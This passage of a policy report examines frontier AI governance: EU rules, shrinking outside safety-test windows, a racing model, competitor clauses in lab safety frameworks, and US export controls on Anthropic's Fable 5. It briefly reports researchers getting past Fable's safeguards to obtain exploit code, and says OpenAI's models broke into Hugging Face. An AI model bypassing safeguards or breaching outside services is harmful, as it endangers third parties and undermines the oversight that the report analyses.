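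By refusing to sign, Meta avoided the Code's requirement for outside evaluators, but not the Act's duties or the AI Office's power to inspect a model. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the requirement for outside evaluators.

These cases are poor evidence that developers are leaving countries to avoid safety review. They all predate August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand access to models, so they cannot show how companies will respond to that power. Companies also announce launches more readily than decisions not to launch, so this list might omit a developer that quietly dropped a European release because it feared an inspection.

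### When strict markets set practice elsewhere

A strict market can also raise standards outside its borders. In what scholars call the Brussels effect, a company follows EU rules everywhere because maintaining one product is cheaper than maintaining two. Slaughter and May cite Anthropic as a company that has already changed its products worldwide to meet EU rules. They also describe Anthropic's new technique for hiding watermarks in generated text, which angered some users because it can affect the model's word choice.

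The same incentive can apply to safety testing as to watermarks. Testing a model costs the same whether the developer sells it in one country or fifty, and running separate tests for each country would waste time. Anthropic has one Frontier Compliance Framework for both California's SB 53 and the EU Code. Under this framework, outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without training to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic uses their findings in its launch decisions. California does not require outside evaluators, so customers there may benefit from testing that Anthropic has promised to European regulators.

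American state laws also influence developers. For regulatory purposes, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk partly by thresholds for deaths and financial damage that match those in state laws. New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. A developer with customers in all these places has good reason to build one system that satisfies the strictest rule on each point.

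It is harder to show that the rules caused the testing. Anthropic used outside evaluators in 2023, two years before the EU published its Code, and might have continued without it. Meta declined to sign the Code, which shows that a company can operate in the European market without accepting every European standard. The standard may also weaken, since The Next Web reports that the Commission has agreed to scale back parts of the AI Act to make Europe more competitive.

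Better evidence would come from comparing models a developer offers in Europe with models it offers only elsewhere. If both received the same outside tests, with the same time and access, keeping a product out of Europe would do little to reduce review. If developers regularly gave outside testers less access to the models they kept out of Europe, Europe's strict rules would mainly protect European customers. Mythos 5.1 cannot settle this, because Anthropic restricted it to US organizations but released the same weights to the public under the name Fable 5.1.

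## Whether competition shortens or removes testing

UK AISI had no chance to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. Outsiders who do get a model early may have only a few days with it. The usual explanation is that a developer that waits for testing can lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

There is good evidence that some outside tests have been very short. It is less clear that tests are getting steadily shorter, and even less clear that competition is the reason.

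### How a test can shrink and still count

A developer can truthfully report in a system card that outside experts tested a model even if the experts had only three days, the wrong version or a slow connection.

The simplest way for a developer to limit external testing is to give evaluators fewer days with the model. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, according to Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects the access times that developers and evaluators have disclosed.

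Testers may also get an earlier version than customers do. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and tested an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before the final version. A later version of the same model can be noticeably more capable, as UK AISI learned from Mythos Preview.

Restricted access can waste testers' limited time. Axios reported in July 2026 that testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Suppose four groups share a connection that handles 10 million tokens an hour, giving each group 2.5 million. An attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack can use 100 million tokens, which would take one group 40 hours. Working around the clock for a week, the group could finish four such attempts, whereas UK AISI's published results for Mythos Preview are based on ten.

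A developer can also change a model after launch without testing it again. In October 2024, Anthropic raised its threshold for a new full assessment from three months' worth of later improvements to six. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. That is a sensible reason, but more changes could then build up between assessments.

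A developer can also publish its system card weeks after launch, or never publish one. Without the card, outsiders cannot tell whether the model passed its tests or was never tested.

### Two companies and a two-week test

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) takes its title from a standard problem in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does.

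To apply this to testing, suppose Larkfield and an invented rival, Fenmoor, have similar models ready, and each could give outsiders two weeks to test its model. If they launch on the same day, each earns $300 million. If one launches two weeks earlier, it takes $60 million of sales from the other. Testing cuts each company's expected accident losses from $40 million to $10 million. The table shows what each company earns after those losses.

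| | Fenmoor tests | Fenmoor skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield tests** | Each earns $290 million | Larkfield $230 million, Fenmoor $320 million |
| **Larkfield skips the test** | Larkfield $320 million, Fenmoor $230 million | Each earns $260 million |

Larkfield earns $30 million more by skipping testing, whether or not Fenmoor tests. Fenmoor faces the same choice, so both skip and earn $260 million each, although each would have earned $290 million if both had tested.

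More generally, let *b* be the test's value to the company that runs it and *g* the value of a head start. A company always gains *g* − *b* by skipping the test, which here is $60 million − $30 million = $30 million. The trap exists whenever *b* is positive but smaller than *g*.

A rule that covers both companies prevents either from getting a head start by skipping the test. Both then earn $290 million, so both have a selfish reason to support the rule. But if the rule covers only Larkfield, Larkfield earns $230 million and Fenmoor earns $320 million. A company can therefore sincerely favor compulsory testing for everyone and still refuse to test before its competitors do.

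To deter a company from skipping the test, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must also exceed $30 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be too small. The European maximum for a company of Larkfield's size, $60 million, would be enough if the company thought it was more likely than not to have to pay. No law requires this particular test, so the comparison shows only how large a fine would need to be.

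The model's prediction of a race depends on the numbers used. If some customers refuse to buy untested AI models, and skipping the test loses Larkfield $40 million in sales, the test becomes worth $70 million to Larkfield, and the company will test regardless of what Fenmoor does.

Dario Amodei believes that pressures like this exist. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to explain this to the companies they had turned down. He says those companies then usually became much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have the same effect. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The account also comes from a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and it concerns safety practices in general, not the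 length of tests.

A large lead also removes the trap. If Fenmoor's model is six months from completion, Larkfield can wait two weeks and still launch first, so *g* falls to zero. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A two-week test should therefore make a company lose its place only when two launches are already close together.

Repeated launches can also encourage companies to keep testing. Suppose each company tests for as long as the other does, and never tests again once the other has skipped. Skipping gains a company $30 million once and then costs it $30 million at every later launch. If it values each launch at a fraction *d* of the one before, it will keep testing as long as *d* is at least one half. But this works only if each company can see whether the other tested. A company that quietly gave testers a worse connection would defeat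 the arrangement, because its rival would notice a missing test much sooner than a poor one.

### What testers and a former safety leader reported

The best-known evidence that testing time has declined is a Financial Times story from April 2025. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarizes its main finding, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days.

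TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) describes accounts from eight people who were OpenAI employees or outside testers. Sources recalled having six months to test GPT-4 before its release and finding worrying capabilities only after two months. Some expected to have less than a week to test o3, the company's upcoming model. They attributed the change to OpenAI's wish to keep its competitive edge. One person testing o3 called the shift "a recipe for disaster". City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes another remark: "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

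Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are." When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated safety framework. Neither reply disputed the lengths of time.

The finding about GPT-4 is the most important detail because it connects short tests to missed capabilities. Testers who needed two months to find a capability would have missed it in a one-week test if they had worked the same way. But the press accounts don't identify the capabilities or give the hours of work needed to find them.

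METR said its work on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, took three weeks, while other testers of o3 reportedly had less than a week. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI gave some groups much more time than others, but then "days instead of months" is a poor summary of all outside testing at OpenAI that spring.

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they had far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The story covered the industry in general and described American companies as racing to get models to market. It also mentioned rising computing costs, which would constrain testers even if developers gave them as much time as before.

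David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had led the safety reports for 12 launches, and he wrote that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). He argued that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

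Robinson also criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). This criticism directly challenges Dean Ball's view that developers learn to make models safe largely by watching people use them. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

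Robinson was well placed to know how OpenAI prepared its launch reports. The passages that news outlets quoted describe a culture of haste, which supports the claim that launches put pressure on safety work. But they don't include a particular outside test that OpenAI shortened or the amount of testing time lost.

### What the disclosed times show

Chen compiled the list of access times using research by Claude, then spot-checked and corrected it. Most entries quote a system card or an evaluator's report. The table gives the entries that allow the best comparisons.

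| Model | Launch | Tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before launch; access time not stated |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly a single week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) |
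| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The entries mostly fit the other evidence but don't fully confirm it. The GPT-4 system card is compatible with the six months that the Financial Times reported, but it doesn't include the length of access. For o3, the 15 days in the system card match the other figure of three weeks if they were working days.

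METR's time testing OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to about three weeks in April 2025, the month of the Financial Times story. It was three weeks again that August and two weeks in November. Comparing GPT-4 with Opus 4.6 suggests that testing time fell from months to days, but those models come from different companies.

UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fits the complaints better. It had eight days with Opus 4.5 (about six working days if the system card counted weekends) and three working days with Opus 4.6. The time fell by about half from one model to the next, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Anthropic described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

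A short testing window can produce no result, as happened with Apollo Research and Opus 4.6. Apollo received one version on 24 January and another on 26 January, ten days before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. To its credit, Anthropic reported this in the system card, where it could have simply listed Apollo among the testers.

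These testing periods also look short by the field's own standards. Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and the evaluators' AEF-1 standard gives the same figure for substantially new systems. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6. None of the testing periods in the table reaches 20 business days, though METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its launch. Evaluators have an interest in longer tests, but independent experts drafted the Code, in a process coordinated by the European Commission's AI Office.

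The list has a serious selection problem, which Chen acknowledges. It includes only models for which someone disclosed a time, and many others had outside tests of unknown length. Suppose Larkfield releases five models and gives testers 20 days, 10 days, 5 days, none and none. If it discloses only the first two figures, its average appears to be 15 days when the true average is 7. Selective disclosure could also bias the average downward, because evaluators who feel rushed have a reason to publish how little time they had. The list has one Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose testers had "a number of weeks", and none from Meta or xAI.

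### Launches without a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the company's name for a system card. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release.

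That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping them.

xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at its competitor Anthropic, called the launch reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. The public had no results to check this against for most of the summer.

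OpenAI gave a different reason for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying that the model was not a frontier model and did not need one.

The reports in these cases were missing or late, but all three companies could still have done all the testing they described. It is unclear whether competition caused the delays. A team in a hurry might launch before its report is ready, but Google and OpenAI both gave reasons based on the type of release. Writing up finished tests also takes much less time than running them.

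All three launches came before California's SB 53 took effect. For a new frontier model, a delay of three or six weeks would now probably break that law, and calling the launch experimental might not excuse it. But the maximum fine is small compared with the value of the head start, which is $60 million in the example.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competition in their safety frameworks. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic promises to do more if it is ahead or if its rivals behave well.

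When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that adjusting its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

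Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported criticism of the update, including from Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for tighter control of AI. The clause requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain more protective than a competitor's, but how far they can fall still depends heavily on the worst competitor. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 on an invented ten-point scale and a rival launched at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. The condition about overall risk limits such a fall less than it seems to, because weakening one model's safeguards adds little risk once a similar model with almost none is on the market.

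OpenAI would make most of these judgments itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Public acknowledgment is the one condition outsiders could easily check.

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. One executive explained that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," according to a TIME report cited by Semafor.

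The current version of the policy, from July 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clearly leads, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor near that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
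- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. This is a demanding condition, met when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

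Anthropic's two promises to delay also don't cover the situation of Larkfield and Fenmoor, because if a careless rival is close behind, Anthropic doesn't have a clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong safety measures. Anthropic explains that a careful developer that stopped alone could leave the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." It adds that this situation had not yet arisen, and that it would strongly consider a pause even where none of the commitments applied.

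Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to secretly use rivals as an excuse. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that others impose similar risks, it must publish an analysis of how its models and protections compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve the risk report. OpenAI's published summary of its clause on rivals has no equivalent requirement for board approval.

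The clauses in both frameworks concern safeguards and pauses, and neither explicitly permits a developer to shorten an outside test because a rival is about to launch. They still affect testing because a developer with lower requirements has less to prove before it launches. They are also direct evidence that two leading developers expect competition to affect how careful they can be. Promises to stop were common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting a release in nine of the 12 company policies it compared, including Anthropic's earlier version.

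### Whether a shorter test is a worse one

Testers may accomplish more in a week in 2026 than they did in a month in 2023. OpenAI's updated framework relies on automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, and experts check that these tests measure the right things. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports of shortened reviews, so automation may partly explain the shorter reviews.

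Calendar time is a poor measure of testing effort. In 2024, AI Lab Watch distinguished external red-teaming, in which individual experts typically spend about 10 hours each looking for dangerous behavior, from external model evaluation, in which a specialist team runs a partly automated set of tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. An expert who worked for 10 hours during six months of access to GPT-4 did less testing than a team that runs a finished set of tests for a week.

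When releases are frequent, less is also new in each model. Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. UK AISI had tested the earlier model and presumably had much of its equipment ready. A full 20 business days of testing, or four weeks, would have taken 38% of the time between the two launches.

But automation mainly speeds up existing tests. It doesn't help much when those tests are no longer adequate for a model, or when the model behaves in a way nobody expected. Apollo turned down a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it needed time to develop experiments, not because its existing ones ran too slowly. Early testing also missed the worrying capabilities in GPT-4 that took two months to appear.

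A short test is reasonable for a small update to a familiar model, but not for a model with new abilities. The disclosed testing times don't clearly follow this pattern. UK AISI's results show large jumps in hacking skill between models a few months apart, so a developer that expects a small update can be wrong.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Competition does not always force leading developers to hurry. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January.

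Anthropic paused pretraining mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race and writes that no security incident prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary. OpenAI had also paused model training that summer, according to Axios, but only after its models broke into Hugging Face.

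The six-week delay seems to postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the group's model gives a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay. The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues, so researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and the next run benefits when it starts. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

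Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses new models for capabilities research could have a larger effect if the company continued it. Lifland's group estimates that applying the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a public deception. Outsiders can't settle the question without access to Anthropic's training schedule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, had already told Fortune (2026) in September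 that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc slowdowns.

Taken at face value, the delay is good evidence that a leading company can tolerate a wait. Twenty business days of outside testing would take two-thirds as long as Anthropic's voluntary delay. But Anthropic delayed a training run, where customers lose nothing immediately, rather than a finished product that a rival was about to match. It also used the time for its own security and alignment work. Amodei doesn't expect goodwill to be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and in the November essay he asked for compulsory testing of every frontier company.

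### Data that would show a trend

Developers could settle most of this by publishing four dates with every system card: when each outside group first had working access, when it received the version that customers would get, when it finished, and when the model launched. They would also need to report how much computing power the group could use, whether the safeguards were off, and how many hours its staff spent. Models that no outsider tested would have to be included as zeros to remove the selection problem in Chen's list.

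Researchers should then compare how much testing time the same evaluator gets at the same company over successive models. If METR's time with OpenAI's models and UK AISI's time with Anthropic's both fell over several models, and their staff hours and computing did not rise to compensate, testing would really have declined.

Showing that competition shortened testing would require comparing launches within two weeks of a rival's with launches further from any rival's. If models had similar advances in ability, but testers had a median of 5 working days before launches close to a rival's and 12 before the others, competition would be the most likely explanation. Equal times would suggest that something else shortened testing, such as better tools or more frequent releases.

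The most useful record would show the day testers found each serious fault. If they found 18 of 20 in the first five days, a one-week test would miss few. If they found half after the third week, when a discovery like the one in GPT-4 would come, most of the tests in Chen's list ended too early to find those faults.

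## Whether US developers can still decline government review

A US developer can lawfully launch a model without federal testing, because no US statute requires it. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, and OpenAI cut back a launch because the White House asked it to. How voluntary federal review is depends on what would happen to a company that refused. No leading developer is publicly known to have refused since June, so most of the evidence comes from how officials treated companies that cooperated.

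### The agreements and the June order

On 5 May 2026, CAISI extended its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of leading unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST expects the results to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a launch.

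Trump's order of 2 June added a voluntary review process for models that score as exceptionally good at hacking on a classified NSA benchmark. Developers can request a decision on whether a model qualifies while they are still developing it. The order allows federal agencies up to 30 days with a qualifying model before other trusted partners receive it, down from 90 in a leaked draft that Trump declined to sign.

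The order's clause on licensing protects developers less than it seems. Under the text the White House published, nothing "in this section" authorizes a compulsory license or preclearance. That wording does not stop an agency from using powers it already has under other laws, such as export-control law, and a later clause expressly preserves those powers. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Just Security points out that the administration could not have set up a permit system through this order anyway, because the order cites no statute that would support one.

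Most early readers of Trump's AI cyber executive order saw it as restrained. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate the industry. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* pointed out that a compulsory system would also need a government benchmark for dangerous models. The Commerce Department acted ten days after Trump signed the order, without waiting for the benchmark.

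### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a license. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening.

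In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers in the weeks before launch, and that they and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The case therefore shows that a developer can cooperate before launch and still lose its product three days afterward, and is not an example of the government punishing a refusal.

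The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models the company tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless coding work more often.

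Lutnick let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed.

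Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, and would provide computing power for government tests. Some of this continued existing work, but the company's commitments were now broader, and the government had shown what it might do if Anthropic broke them.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

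OpenAI was preparing its own launch while Anthropic negotiated. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to give GPT-5.6 at first only to partners that the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI began a preview for about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

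OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the most capable version, found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. Sol therefore stayed below the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and OpenAI's own standards did not require the short preview. OpenAI agreed to it as the best way to reach a broad launch within weeks, but objected to the process becoming the "long-term default".

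CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that account in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

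Both accounts can be accurate, because a developer may not legally need permission but may still wait for a sign that nobody will shut its product down.

Larkfield's finances show how much that sign could be worth. Its next model would earn $4 million a day. Federal review would delay the launch by ten days, at a cost of $40 million, because the rest of the 30-day window overlaps with work the company has to do anyway. A 19-day shutdown like Fable's would cost $76 million, so refusing review is cheaper on average unless the chance of a shutdown is above about 53%. But Larkfield could not know that a shutdown would last only 19 days. If it expected 90, the cost would be $360 million, and cooperating would be cheaper once the chance passed 11%. The threat of a shutdown with no fixed end can therefore make it hard for a developer to refuse voluntary review, even if officials rarely carry out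 the threat.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), made the threat fairly explicit at a House budget hearing in July. When Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know what to expect if they ignore the order's pathway, because the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread (S&P Global, 2026). His answer is the best public evidence of what might happen if a developer refuses. It is not written policy, but his bureau administers the controls.

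### The legal theory behind the controls

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a license to export something. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found nothing new in the method but called the breadth of this order unprecedented. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licenses, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters.

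The government's argument depends on treating the use of a chatbot as an export. Under export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The Commerce Department would then have to show that a company releases a model's technology by letting someone send the model questions.

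Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that step doubtful. A user sees Fable's answers but never its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

Commerce could reply that answers do reveal the technology, because a rival can train its own model on them. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for a chatbot when it does not count for object code.

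The letter was also broader than one of the rules it cited. That rule concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere and did not identify any such use. The letter also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law seems a better fit for a new AI model, though Commerce would still have to show that access to the model is an export.

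To get around the difficulty, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop some other controlled item. This argument would work for instructions on building a particular weapon, but Lutnick's letter named the models and not any kind of answer.

Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which makes it less likely that a judge will decide the question. Until one does, other companies cannot tell how broadly the theory applies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty for cloud-computing companies as well as AI developers.

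Even if the theory is right, it gives the government power only over foreign access. Anthropic shut out its American customers because it could not check nationality in real time, and a developer that could check might keep selling at home. The law seems firmest on foreign employees, because giving one direct access to a model's weights probably is a release of technology. But applying it there does the least for safety review, since Commerce could disrupt research inside a company without anyone having tested the model.

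### Licensing, precaution or favoritism

People have interpreted these events as a de facto licensing system, a reasonable response to danger, or pressure on a company the administration dislikes. The table compares the order's terms with how officials treated each release.

| | June order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to launch | Not required | Not required at launch; license for foreign users three days later | Not required, according to the White House |
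| Early users | Developer and officials choose partners together | Government approved some US organizations for Mythos 5 | Government approved about 20 companies |
| Criteria | Classified cyber benchmark | None in the letter | None published |
| Length | Up to 30 days | Open-ended; lasted 19 days | Open-ended; lasted 13 days |
| Penalty for refusing | None | Civil and criminal | None stated |

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case for the first reading. Its author, Adam Conner, accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Conner works at a left-leaning think tank, but Dean Ball, who opposes approval before release, had reached a similar view by June. In the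 essay on Hyperdimensional, he called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

The comparison to licensing describes the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic well, but it fits the whole industry less well, because a normal licensing system covers every comparable product and lets a company apply, get an answer and appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts the comparison but calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after the launch, without a formal test or an agreed threshold.

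The administration gave security as its reason. Kessler told the committee that the letter was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, diversion means a product reaches someone who should not have it.

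There is a reasonable case for acting before investigating. Officials had a report that outsiders had bypassed the safeguards on a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and they did not know how much more the technique could do. Conner concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

But there is little public evidence of danger. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, although Anthropic found that it could do everything described in Amazon's report. A flaw in Fable's safeguards doesn't explain why Commerce blocked Mythos 5, which was meant to have fewer safeguards. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest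 in these comparisons. The government could answer them by publishing its assessment without the details of the technique.

The suspicion of favoritism comes from Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. Anthropic got an order with penalties attached, while OpenAI got a request. Personal relations may have mattered too. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, cite unnamed people who said Amodei's hands-off role in the talks helped reduce friction.

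A simpler explanation for the difference in treatment, however, is timing. Fable was already public when Amazon's report reached the government, so officials could no longer ask for a limited launch. They also restricted OpenAI's model, and they lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks, which suggests they were not trying to cripple the company. Security concerns probably explain most of what happened. But because the government has published no criteria, outsiders cannot rule out that Anthropic's reputation in Washington made officials act faster.

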